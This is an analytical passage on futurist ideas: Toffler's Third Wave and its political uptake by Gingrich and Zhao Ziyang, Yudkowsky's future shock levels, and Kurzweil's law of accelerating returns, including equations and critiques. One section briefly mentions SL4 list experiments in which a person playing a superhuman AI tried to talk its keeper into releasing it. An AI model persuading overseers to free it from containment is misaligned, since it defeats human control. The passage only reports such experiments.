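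*The Third Wave* is also more hopeful than *Future Shock*. Toffler had dwelt on the damage that rapid change does to people, and he now gave equal weight to the harm done by changing too slowly. He attacked the fashionable despair of the 1970s and argued that the next civilization could be saner and more democratic than any before it, given intelligence and some luck. In 1970 he had treated social disorders as symptoms of an illness, but he now saw them as signs that an old society was dying and a new one was being born.

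Toffler acknowledged that the book was "not an objective forecast" and that he could have divided history into 12, 38 or 157 pieces instead of three. He said the wave idea helped him tell truly revolutionary innovations from mere extensions of the industrial past, but it gives no independent test for telling them apart. This makes the scheme harder to correct than a collection of anecdotes, because a believer can always attribute contrary evidence, such as a merger that creates a larger corporation, to the Second Wave's resistance.

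Acceleration still appears in the book, mainly as a claim about how long the waves last. The first took thousands of years and the second three hundred, and Toffler thought it likely that the third would "complete itself in a few decades." This pattern resembles Henry Adams's shrinking phases of history and has a similar weakness, because it rests on only two past cases and a forecast. The forecast now looks too short, since the nation-state, the large corporation and the factory are all still important seventy years after 1955.

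### Newt Gingrich

Toffler's first contacts in Congress were mostly Democrats. In 1975 two of them, John Culver and Charlie Rose, asked the Tofflers to organize a seminar on anticipatory democracy, the scheme for citizens' assemblies that Toffler had proposed in *Future Shock*. The sponsors also wanted a Republican, and the Tofflers suggested Gingrich, a young history teacher from Georgia who had traveled to Chicago in 1971 to hear Alvin speak. Rose later started the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which Al Gore chaired in the 1980s.

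In the summer of 1994, Jeff Eisenach of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, an ally of Gingrich, asked the Tofflers for a short selection of their work to distribute in Washington. Gingrich wrote the foreword. The Republicans won the House that November, and demand soon outgrew the foundation's supply, so Turner Publishing brought out *Creating a New Civilization* commercially in 1995. Most of its roughly 110 pages came from the Tofflers' earlier books.

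As Speaker, Gingrich put *The Third Wave* on his reading list for legislators. Mother Jones' *Newt's New-Age Love Gurus* reports that he told the House Ways and Means Committee to ask whether each policy would speed up or slow down the "transition into a third-wave information age." He also advised the American Hospital Association to consider weekly study groups on the Tofflers.

Gingrich already wanted to move power from Washington to states, markets and individuals. Pitney (1996) explains in *Understanding Newt Gingrich* that Toffler's ideas let him present these aims as historically necessary as well as desirable. Gingrich liked to hold up a vacuum tube of a kind the air traffic control system still used and compare it with a computer chip as powerful as three million tubes. He blamed liberal Democrats for keeping government in the vacuum-tube era.

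But the theory that an information age is coming is a poor guide to particular policies. Gingrich suggested a tax break to help the poorest Americans buy laptops, then quickly withdrew the idea. As Pitney reports, the libertarian editor Virginia Postrel thought it showed the faith in government planning that Gingrich claimed to reject. Gingrich also predicted that telemedicine and artificial intelligence would cut the cost of health care. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had trained as a doctor, called this "nonsense on stilts," because medicine that keeps people alive longer also leaves more old people who need treatment.

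Gingrich also left out much of what Toffler had written. Robert Borosage of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, listed the omissions in *What Gingrich Skipped in His Guru's Bible*, a January 1995 Los Angeles Times column. Toffler's first principle for government in the new age was "minority power." He wanted voting rules that would help minorities win representation, such as cumulative voting, in which each voter has several votes and may give them all to one candidate. He also wanted to move many decisions up to international bodies, which would regulate multinational companies, currencies and the arms trade. Gingrich's party opposed almost all of this. Its leaders wanted to send power down to the states. Toffler's rule that each decision belongs at the right level could justify that as easily as it could justify a stronger United Nations.

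Borosage was right about the selective reading, and Toffler agreed with much of this criticism. He supported abortion rights, disliked the religious right and asked The New York Times to print in capital letters, "NEWT GINGRICH IS NOT TOFFLER!" But he had high hopes for his friend, and told Judis that twenty or thirty pages of a biography of Benjamin Disraeli, the Victorian prime minister who remade the Conservative Party, could describe Gingrich.

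### Zhao Ziyang

*The Third Wave* had a greater effect on policy in China than in the United States. Dong Leshan, a translator at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, heard people discussing it wherever he went on a trip to America in 1981, and he described it in *Dushu*, an influential magazine. The Tofflers lectured in Beijing and Shanghai in January 1983. That March, a Beijing publisher printed 3,000 copies of a translation for restricted circulation, omitting some of Toffler's criticisms of Marx.

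On October 9, 1983, Zhao opened a conference on what he called the "New Technological Revolution." He told officials in charge of economic and scientific policy that, according to Toffler, developing countries might reach a Third Wave economy by "an entirely new route," without first going through all of the Second Wave. The idea had an obvious appeal for China, which had missed the industrial revolution. Zhao set up research groups in Beijing and Shanghai to work out what China should do, and one follow-up conference drew about 1,600 officials, experts and scientists.

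The Communist Party's propagandists, who understood the book well, attacked it in February 1984. Toffler gave new technology the role that Marx gave the victory of socialism over capitalism, so a reader who accepted Toffler's theory no longer needed Marx's. The authorities briefly banned the book, then lifted the ban and the earlier restrictions. Publishers printed as many as a million copies between 1983 and 1988. In a 1986 survey, 78.6 percent of college students said they had read it.

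The Tofflers remembered an even greater success in the C-SPAN interview. Heidi spoke of millions of copies, all pirated, and Alvin said that at one time only the speeches of Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had sold better. He also said that the main attack on the book came before Zhao's speech, although it came four months after. He called the book "the bible of the democratic movement" and said that its readers had marched in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Many of the marchers probably had read it, since most students had, but this doesn't show that it inspired them to march. A columnist who once interviewed Toffler recalls in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the book gave young people a sense that they could create their own future. Zhao used its ideas for a program of state investment. When he received the Tofflers in 1988 and they asked about freedom of expression, he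 replied that democracy could advance only if there was stability.

The main result of this program was the 863 Program, which still influences Chinese technology policy. In March 1986 four scientists wrote to Deng about the New Technological Revolution and urged him to fund advanced research. Deng approved and gave the task to Zhao, whose officials planned fifteen projects with a budget of ten billion yuan. Almost a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. After the party removed Zhao in 1989 for opposing martial law, official accounts credited Deng with the program.

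China's leaders would very likely have invested in computers without Toffler. Deng had called for rapid progress in computing and automation as early as 1978, according to *Information Fantasies*, an essay in the art journal e-flux. Zhao also drew on reports from Japan and on *Megatrends*, a 1982 bestseller by the American forecaster John Naisbitt. But Toffler gave Zhao a reason to invest urgently, and a way to discuss the future that did not depend on the contest between socialism and capitalism. The New York Review of Books links China's ambition to overtake the West in technology to the fascination of reformers like Zhao with *The Third Wave*.

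The shortcut did not work as Zhao had hoped, and China reached the information age through the largest Second Wave in history. About a fifth of its people lived in towns and cities in 1980, and more than 60 percent did by 2020. Around 2010 it became the world's largest manufacturer. Judis had objected in 1995 that the Asian countries with high-technology industries had all industrialized first. A more modest version of Toffler's idea has held up better, as many poor countries went straight to mobile phones without building a full landline network.

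### Toffler and his corporate clients

Toffler worked for large companies before *Future Shock* appeared. According to EBSCO's *Alvin Toffler*, IBM hired him to report on how computers would affect society, which put him in touch with many of the field's early theorists. He also wrote a study for Xerox.

Toffler's most ambitious assignment came in 1968, when AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, asked him to rethink its mission. In 1972 he advised its executives to break up the company. He published the report, with later comments, as *The Adaptive Corporation* (1985). According to Kirkus Reviews, Toffler heard nothing from AT&T for years. Sympathizers inside the company thought the report too "overdramatic, apocalyptic, sensational" for management and passed copies around privately. A revised version later circulated more openly.

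The report arrived at a bad time. In April 1972 AT&T had appointed a new chairman, John deButts, and *Antitrust, Computer Inquiry II and the Break-up of AT&T*, on the site History of Computer Communications, describes him as determined to end the company's tolerance of change. The Justice Department sued in November 1974 to break up the monopoly, and on January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies under a settlement. Toffler did not claim to have caused the breakup. His advice was good, but it didn't require unusual foresight, because regulators had begun to let other companies connect equipment to AT&T's network in 1968 and soon afterward let rivals sell long-distance lines to businesses.

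Toffler told C-SPAN that people had founded and reorganized companies based on his books, but he did not name any. The best-known story about the books' influence on business is that Ted Turner got the idea for CNN, his 24-hour news channel, from *The Third Wave*. Turner told this story himself, but he had announced the channel in May 1979, the year before the book came out. His company later published Toffler's *Creating a New Civilization*.

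In 1996 the Tofflers and Tom Johnson, a business consultant, founded the consulting firm Toffler Associates. According to Toffler Associates' *The Lifelong Learner*, the firm's purpose is to apply the ideas of the Third Wave for clients around the world. In January 2016, Toffler Associates (2016) announced that its revenue had grown by 106 percent in the previous year. The press release gives no dollar amount, so the figure could describe a small firm that won one large contract. Today the firm advises government and commercial clients, and in its description of its services, *We Deliver Future Proof® Solutions*, it promises to help them "thrive amid accelerating change."

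A firm like this does better if its clients believe that change is accelerating. The Tofflers had held that belief for thirty years before they founded the firm, so the firm can't be why they adopted it, but it did give them a reason not to revise it. Kurzweil has had similar business interests.

*Riding the Third Wave* (Toffler, Johnson and Bennigson, 1999), an interview for business readers, shows most clearly what managers were paying for. It warns that the greatest threats to a successful company come from areas its leaders are not watching, which may lie in culture, religion, politics or ethics as well as technology. The advice is sensible, and it also gives managers a strong reason to hire a consultant, because they are badly placed to judge for themselves whether they have missed something.

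### The critics

The Harvard sociologist Daniel Bell had the strongest grounds for complaint about *The Third Wave*, because he had already described the shift from manufacturing to services and theoretical knowledge in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). In *The Cultural Contradictions of Newt Gingrich* (1995), he dismissed Toffler's book as a vast simplification of sociology that was already more than twenty years old, written in "hopped-up prose." Toffler had admitted in his introduction that he was simplifying, and he had named Bell among the writers with rival terms for the new society. But a popular book can simplify older work and still be right, so to damage the theory a critic has to show that the simplification led Toffler to wrong conclusions.

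Bell, too, objected that Toffler treats a society as a single whole that changes together when a wave arrives. If societies were like that, Bell asked, how could Buddhism, Judaism, Christianity and Islam have lasted so long while the empires and economic systems around them collapsed? This is partly unfair, because Toffler allowed for several waves in one society at the same time. But he still expected the family, the school, the firm and the state each to take a new form that matched the new way of producing things. The long history of the great religions is good evidence that some institutions don't have to change form when production does.

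Bell also denied that technology overrides a society's values. People adopt or reject a technology according to what they want to protect. Electronic voting, for example, would make instant democracy possible, but the founders of the United States had good reasons to fear hasty decisions, and those reasons still hold.

The history of the electronic cottage supports Bell. According to the US Census Bureau, 2.3 percent of American workers worked mainly at home in 1980. The figure was still below 6 percent in 2019, although most office workers had owned suitable computers for years. The COVID-19 pandemic raised it to almost 18 percent in 2021, and it fell to about 14 percent in 2023. Toffler was right that people could work at home and that many would like it. But the technology alone did not cause the change, because most employers preferred to keep their staff in the office until they had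 no choice.

Borosage also complained that the book was a "melange of pulp sociology, pop culture and hot facts." That fairly describes many pages, but the complaint is mostly about style and does not show that any of Toffler's claims are false.

Judis was more generous than Bell or Borosage. He considered the Tofflers serious students of economic history and thought that both *Future Shock* and *The Third Wave* were still sound. He credited Toffler with foreseeing the personal computer because Toffler had predicted that home computers would soon cost little more than a television set. This was too much credit, since Tandy, an electronics retailer, had been selling a home computer with a screen for about $600 since 1977.

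His criticisms are better. Toffler had written that the economy was decentralizing, and Judis agreed that companies were spinning off divisions and moving work elsewhere. But he argued that control of capital was becoming more concentrated, even in the computer industry, where a few large companies were displacing many small ones. The shirt example helps to explain how both could happen, since cheaper setup makes short production runs profitable, which favors small makers. But software costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Toffler saw the first effect much more clearly than the second. The objection has grown stronger since 1995. By the mid-2020s, seven technology companies accounted for about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The media have de-massified much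 as Toffler expected, into millions of channels, but a handful of companies run the platforms that carry them.

Judis also thought that Toffler pictured the wrong person working at home. A programmer in an electronic cottage may enjoy great freedom. Someone who answers calls for a mail-order company from home is just as much a part of the Third Wave, but has little more power than textile workers paid by the piece in the early industrial revolution. This objection also holds, because the bargaining power of people who work at home still depends on how hard they are to replace.

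Toffler's boldest economic claim was that prosumers would bring the power of the market into question. The reviewer for Time asked how they could do that when they had to buy tools, spare parts and manuals. Judis made the same point about people who build their own decks with materials from Home Depot. The management magazine strategy+business later asked Toffler how one word could cover printing photos, using a cash machine and doing volunteer work. He replied that "economy" covers activities just as different, which have in common only that money changes hands. This is a good defense of the word, since unpaid work matters and economists tend to overlook it, but it does not support his claim about the market. Markets have spread enormously since 1980, most of all in China, where Toffler had many readers.

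### The appeal to people in power

According to the Associated Press obituary, published in the South China Morning Post as *Future Shock author Alvin Toffler, who foresaw digital age’s disruptions, dies*, Toffler was far from alone in noticing the shift from manufacturing to information. But few writers were as good at assuring the public that the upheavals of the time were part of "a larger and more hopeful story."

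That assurance is especially useful to people who have to defend unpopular changes. A politician who closes an agency, or a manager who closes a plant, can describe the losses as the passing of an old civilization. Opponents then seem to cling to the past, whatever their reasons. Toffler encouraged this way of talking in the first sentence of his opening chapter, where he wrote that "blind men everywhere" are trying to suppress the new civilization.

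The theory also plays down the usual divisions between left and right and between employers and workers. Toffler told Judis that the Third Wave's representatives included everybody "from Bill Gates to a receptionist at Microsoft." Gates and the receptionist both want Microsoft to succeed, but they have opposite interests in what it pays receptionists, and Toffler's scheme doesn't account for that conflict. Playing down these divisions was very convenient for a Republican trying to win over Democratic voters, or a Communist premier trying to introduce markets without openly abandoning socialism.

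## Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels

Toffler wrote for people who had trouble keeping up with change. By the late 1990s, some enthusiasts on internet mailing lists were looking forward to technologies so strange that outsiders found them laughable or frightening. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, wrote a short web page that borrowed Toffler's term to describe the gap between these enthusiasts and outsiders. He sorted ideas about the future into five "future shock levels," according to how radical a technology a person can consider without shock.

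### The five levels

| Level | Ideas | Typical audience |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred, new technology as *Wired* magazine covers it | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, exploration of other planets, major genetic engineering | The average science fiction fan |
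| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The singularity, planet-sized computers, minds far beyond ours, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

Nanotechnology here means machines that build things atom by atom, and uploading means copying a mind into a computer. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and the Extropians were an especially optimistic group of them. Singularitarians wanted to help bring about the singularity. Yudkowsky explained in a 2001 message that he meant "singularity" in Vinge's sense, one of several the word has.

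Yudkowsky placed Toffler's *Future Shock* at only SL1, one level above the everyday, with Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead* and Newt Gingrich's *To Renew America*. This level therefore included the future that had excited Gingrich's Congress.

Yudkowsky (1999) specified in *The Plan to Singularity* that your shock level is the level of technology "with which you're comfortable," not the highest one you have heard of. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, gave a simple test in a website notice, *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*. Your level is the one you can face with "calm acceptance," and you have probably chosen correctly if lower levels seem boring and higher ones flaky. For example, a programmer is at SL2 if they find virtual reality dull, can calmly discuss a cure for aging, and think uploading is nonsense.

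### Advice on persuasion

Yudkowsky meant the scale to help people who wrote for outsiders. By his rule of thumb, an idea one level above the audience produces enthusiasm, and one two levels above produces either wild enthusiasm or disbelief. Ideas three levels above frighten people, and four levels "can get you burned at the stake." He wanted writers to keep some shock because it strengthens good reactions as well as bad ones. In *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a list of mock commandments, he told them to convey enough future shock for the audience to feel it, "but not sufficient that thy audience runs screaming into the night."

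The advice was part of a larger strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. The project needed programmers and donors. Yudkowsky guessed that an article needed at least 1,000 actual readers to produce one helpful recruit, but that an audience already at SL2 or SL3 would produce about ten times as many recruits per reader. So he wanted to start with science fiction magazines and technology sites such as Slashdot.

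Suppose a Singularitarian gives a talk at a science fiction convention, where most of the audience is two levels lower, at SL2. The speaker expects an AI to improve itself until it can rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. On Yudkowsky's advice, the talk would go up one level, to nanotechnology and AI as capable as a person. The speaker could add that nobody can predict what smarter minds would do, but would leave out the feedback loop of self-improvement and the godlike minds at the end of it. The talk would offer knowledge and an end to poverty before it offered immortality, because many people have learned to disapprove of wanting to live forever. Anyone who was still curious could read the rest on a website. (The rule was loose. Elsewhere in the plan, Yudkowsky was willing to describe SL4 in detail to an SL2 audience.)

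This restraint is partly for the benefit of listeners' friends, who may be at SL0 and hear the highlights secondhand, out of order and without the argument.

Yudkowsky insisted that the speaker must not lie. His test was "invariance under the whole story," meaning that someone who later learns everything should not feel that the short version was false. The speaker may be vague about how superhuman minds would help humanity and let each listener imagine as much as they can, but may not describe a team of slightly improved humans making scientific discoveries, because a listener who later visited the website would see that the speaker had never believed it.

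Yudkowsky argued that the modest version and the full one raise the same hopes, risks and moral questions, and differ only in scale. But the scale is a large part of what people would want to judge. Someone might welcome a cleverer research team but object strongly to taking the solar system apart, and a listener who has heard only the vague version would not know to object.

### From a sickness to a mark of standing

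Toffler used "future shock" to mean a harm that events did to people, while Yudkowsky applied the term to ideas. Their remedies therefore differed. Toffler wanted to regulate change so that people could bear it, but Yudkowsky wrote in August 1999 that he approved of spreading "transhumanist levels of future-shock tolerance." Toffler had also proposed citizens' assemblies to discuss the future, whereas Yudkowsky thought it might be best to reach the singularity without its ever becoming a matter of public policy, although he doubted that this was possible.

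Later writers often conflated the two ideas. The Foresight notice opened with "How much change can you handle?", which is Toffler's question. Hughes (2011), in *How shocked will you be by the future?*, introduced the scale soon after quoting Toffler's phrase "shattering stress and disorientation," without noting the change of subject. The two ideas differ because someone who is comfortable discussing uploading may still be unable to cope with losing a job. Yudkowsky himself expected the singularity to overwhelm people, writing in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) that "It'll be a madhouse" if it happened in public and took longer than a few milliseconds.

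Among enthusiasts, "future shock" became a term of praise. When Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for Singularitarians in April 1999, he described the Extropians' list at its best as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock." He also treated a high tolerance for future shock as a qualification for power. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he described a nightmare in which the board of his proposed Singularity Institute consisted of donors who had "never really adjusted, emotionally, to the concept" and who lost their nerve or started meddling with the AI's design when it was almost ready to run.

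A board member who hesitated at that moment might also have a good reason, and the scale can't distinguish a sound objection from a loss of nerve. Toffler's theory had a similar weakness, since he counted doubts about accelerating change as a symptom of future shock.

People soon used the levels more loosely. When a member of the Extropians' list suggested in October 2000 that New Agers would score high, Yudkowsky replied that the scale measured what no longer shocks a person. He put New Agers at about "SL -3," because pyramids could still impress them. But he conceded that nearly everyone was now using the levels to describe what fascinates people, and said he should probably revise his page to match.

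Yudkowsky also named a mailing list, SL4, after the highest level. When he announced its first online chat, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list and said its moderators preferred advanced topics to the basics. Its members discussed, among other things, whether people could keep a superhuman AI safely locked up. One member, Justin Corwin, reported on experiments in which a person playing the AI tried to talk another person into releasing it. The chat room was friendlier to beginners, at least sometimes, though according to its web page, the stranger who answered a newcomer's question might know nothing about the Singularity.

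A list like this saves its members from repeating the same introductory arguments. People who find the subject absurd are also unlikely to join or stay. By 2011 SL4 was almost inactive. Much of the discussion had moved to blogs, including LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had helped to start and which was roughly a thousand times as active.

The Foresight notice called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering," meaning the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread. A meme, in Richard Dawkins's original sense, is an idea that passes from person to person somewhat as a gene passes from parent to child. The notice did not endorse any level as "correct," but it suggested careful wording as a way to move people up the scale. These remarks are somewhat inconsistent, because there is little reason to move people up unless the higher levels are better in some way. Michael Anissimov, who wrote a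 popular introduction to the levels, had a professional interest in moving people up. The Singularity Institute's newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004) lists him as the institute's advocacy director.

### The objections on LessWrong

In the LessWrong post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, Peter de Blanc questioned whether rising shock levels are a sign of good judgment. He took the levels to measure belief in radical technologies and observed that they mostly go up as people learn more. A rational person should never be able to predict which way their own opinion will move, because if they expect tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate, they should raise it today.

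De Blanc's explanation was that people picture the single most likely future instead of weighing many possible ones. He imagined two forecasters considering four technologies over the next century: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. An ignorant forecaster gives each of them a 20 percent chance. A knowledgeable one gives molecular manufacturing 70 percent, faster-than-light travel 8 percent and the other two 1 percent each. Both sets of figures add up to 0.8, so on average the two expect the same number of new technologies. One commenter worked out the full odds, treating the four as independent:

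| Technologies that arrive | Ignorant forecaster | Knowledgeable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 27% |
| One | 41% | 66% |
| Two or more | 18% | 7% |

The ignorant forecaster thinks a very strange future is more likely than the knowledgeable one does. But if each must describe one future, including only what they think is more likely than not, the ignorant forecaster describes a world with nothing new and the knowledgeable one includes molecular manufacturing. Other people then place them at SL0 and SL3, respectively. De Blanc made an exception for SL4, which depends on the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than many.

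Several commenters replied that he had misread the scale, which measures comfort. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can rationally predict that they will be less afraid of heights by the end. A former Singularitarian wrote that he could comfortably discuss any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen.

The commenters were right about Yudkowsky's definition, and their point further weakens the case for treating a high level as an achievement, because exposure makes people comfortable with false ideas as well as true ones. A person who spent years among believers in perpetual motion would presumably learn to discuss it calmly too. In his later essay *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argued that even a good future would shock people who arrived without time to adapt, but he had come to reject the related idea that shocking people shows you are right.

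Yudkowsky's career illustrates the difference between comfort and belief. In 1999 he wanted to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He was at SL4 both times, but he had reversed his opinion of what such a machine would do.

In another comment, a reader asked who considers higher levels "more correct," as de Blanc said people do. If Alice is at SL4 and Bob is at SL0, Alice thinks Bob becomes more correct with each step up, and Bob thinks Alice becomes more correct with each step down. The direction in which people move therefore can't show who is right, especially in a community like SL4, where anyone who moved down had less reason to stay and be counted.

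### The scale since human-level AI became news

Yudkowsky put human-equivalent AI at SL3, the level of the committed transhumanist. Newspapers, legislators and investors now discuss it routinely, and office workers use AI systems every day. Since SL0 is whatever technology people use in daily life, much of what was near the top of the scale in 1999 is now at the bottom. Medical immortality and travel to other planets, which he placed one level lower at SL2, are still far from everyday life.

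The levels therefore don't show the order in which technologies will arrive. They may not form a single scale of attitudes either. Psychologists who build such scales, called Guttman scales, check that people who accept a harder item nearly always accept the easier ones. Yudkowsky offered his levels as a rule of thumb and did no such check. A lawyer today might rely on an AI assistant but be horrified by the genetic engineering of children, which would not fit the order of his levels.

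Americans have become more worried about AI as it has become more familiar. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. This does not contradict Yudkowsky, since a person can be worried without being shocked, but it suggests that getting people used to an idea will not necessarily win their support.

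The scale is still useful for describing the distance between a speaker and an audience, especially when the subject is danger. Nuclear war is an SL0 disaster that nearly everyone can imagine, an asteroid strike is perhaps SL2, and an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control is SL4. A legislator who is comfortable regulating chatbots may find the SL4 scenario too silly to discuss. By the scale's rule for placing oneself, people at every level find the ideas above them absurd, whether or not those ideas are sound, so the legislator's reaction is poor evidence about the size of the risk.

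## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Yudkowsky's levels rank technologies by how strange they seem and give no dates. Ray Kurzweil thought he understood the pace of technology well enough to write equations for it. He named his theory the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it further in a 2001 essay.

In the 1999 book, the law is part of a larger theory about time. Kurzweil proposes that the interval between important events in any process gets longer as disorder grows and shorter as order grows. He defines order as information that fits a purpose, so a random string of letters has very little order. Evolution increases order, so its important events come faster and faster.

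In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) concentrates on how technological progress feeds itself. People use the products of one stage to make the next. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he writes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design computers on other computers. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on improving it, and the growth rate itself rises. Each method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but by then another method is ready to replace it.

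Kurzweil applies the law to living things as well as machines. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main body plans of animals took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Technology then overtook biological evolution as the fastest process. He reckons that more technological change occurred in the nineteenth century than in the nine centuries before it, and more in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in all of the nineteenth.

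The law makes claims about both the price of computing and technological change in general, which is much harder to measure than prices.

### The equations

Kurzweil's model has three quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and t, time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = aW

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, because engineers use computers to design better ones:

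dW/dt = bV

Replacing V with aW gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which means exponentially:

W = W₀e^(abt)

Here W₀ is the knowledge at the start. If ab is 0.35 a year, for example, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years.

Kurzweil thought the historical data showed something faster than this, so he added N, the amount that people spend on computation. He assumed that N also grows exponentially and that it multiplies the effect of computing power:

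dW/dt = bNV = abNW

The growth rate of W is now abN, which rises in step with spending. If spending doubles every decade, a growth rate of 10 percent becomes 20 percent after ten years and 40 percent after twenty. This is double exponential growth. If N = ce^(gt), the solution is

W = Ke^((abc/g)e^(gt))

where K is a constant.

The 2001 essay has a mistake at this point. Its final formula amounts to a constant raised to the power of t², which makes the growth rate rise by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The mistake did not affect his forecasts, because he took them from a separate formula, which he fitted to data on twentieth-century machines:

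calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This one is a true double exponential. The table shows what it implies.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 (one every 28 hours) | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

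Kurzweil's equations explain less than they seem to. He never measures knowledge (W) separately from computing power (V), so he can't check whether knowledge grows as the model assumes. He also takes the numbers in the fitted formula from the price data instead of deriving them from the equations.

The shape of the curve is also sensitive to how quickly existing knowledge, W, produces new knowledge. In the appendix, Kurzweil considers what happens if knowledge grows in proportion to W^p. If p is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, as in the hyperbolic curve. Kurzweil finds this hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But he does not discuss values of p below 1, where each discovery makes the next one somewhat harder to find. If p is one half and spending stays constant, knowledge eventually grows only with the square of time, which is much slower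 than any exponential.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most famous prediction is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. He bases it on the claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The total depends on how one counts the progress within each decade. The table compares the results of three methods with the figures in his essay, all in years of progress at the 2000 rate.

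| Rate applied to each decade | 2000–2100 | 2000–2025 | 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its opening rate | 10,230 | 50 | 10 |
| A continuously rising rate | 14,760 | 67 | 14 |
| Its closing rate | 20,460 | 100 | 20 |
| Kurzweil's own figure | about 20,000 | 100 | about 25 |

Kurzweil's figures for the future match the closing-rate method, which overstates the total because it treats each decade as if it had moved at its final speed throughout. On his own premise, the century would bring about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred years of progress would take thirty calendar years, not twenty-five. He also holds that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise the totals. This would also explain why his figure for the twentieth century is higher than all three methods give, because the early decades would not have been so slow if the doubling time was longer in the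 past.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, thinks this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd." He uses a later version of the figures, in which the twentieth century's achievements would fit into twenty years at the rate of 2000, and further steps would take only fourteen years and then seven. If every step took half as long as the one before, progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubled every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress at the 2000 rate would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress would remain finite at every date.

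Kurzweil's unit, the year of progress, is a bigger problem than his arithmetic. He does not define it in a way that would let two people measure it and get the same answer, so nobody can check whether the rate of progress doubled between 2000 and 2010.

### The price-performance chart

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, from the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. It shows how many calculations per second each delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upward. He reports that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

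The machines used five methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. The growth began long before the first chip and continued through four changes of method. This discovery about computing gave Kurzweil a good reason to expect the growth to continue after Moore's law ended.

In 2011 Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested the curve with better statistics. They examined six long data series on information storage, transmission and processing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six they could reject simple exponential growth but not growth with shrinking doubling times, which supports Kurzweil's description of the past.

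But a single break in the trend could produce the same upward curve. In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus published a larger record of computing costs, going back to calculation by hand. He found an improvement by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. If growth was slow before electronics and fast afterward, a smooth curve fitted to both periods would bend upward and keep bending in the forecast, even though nothing in the later data required it to.

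The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, attacked the most familiar part of the evidence. He showed that people had attached Moore's name to several different claims. In 1965 Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on the cheapest chips to make doubled every year. In 1975 he wrote about the most complex chips instead and changed the period to two years. Others later claimed that computing power doubled every eighteen months, a figure that Moore said he had never given.

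Tuomi also checked the claims against Intel's processors. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and about every 54 months in the Pentium family of the 1990s. Doubling every 18 months from the first processor in 1971 would have produced a chip with about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000, but the Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million.

Tuomi's evidence on prices is more mixed. Economists who corrected for improvements in quality had found that computer prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year in the decades before 1990. Tuomi calculates that prices therefore halved every 45 to 32 months. The correct figures are about 37 and 23 months, still longer than eighteen. He also reports a study in which quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. At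 the last rate, prices halve in sixteen months. Kurzweil would have predicted this acceleration, although Tuomi notes that another method gives a decline of only 17 percent a year in the late 1990s.

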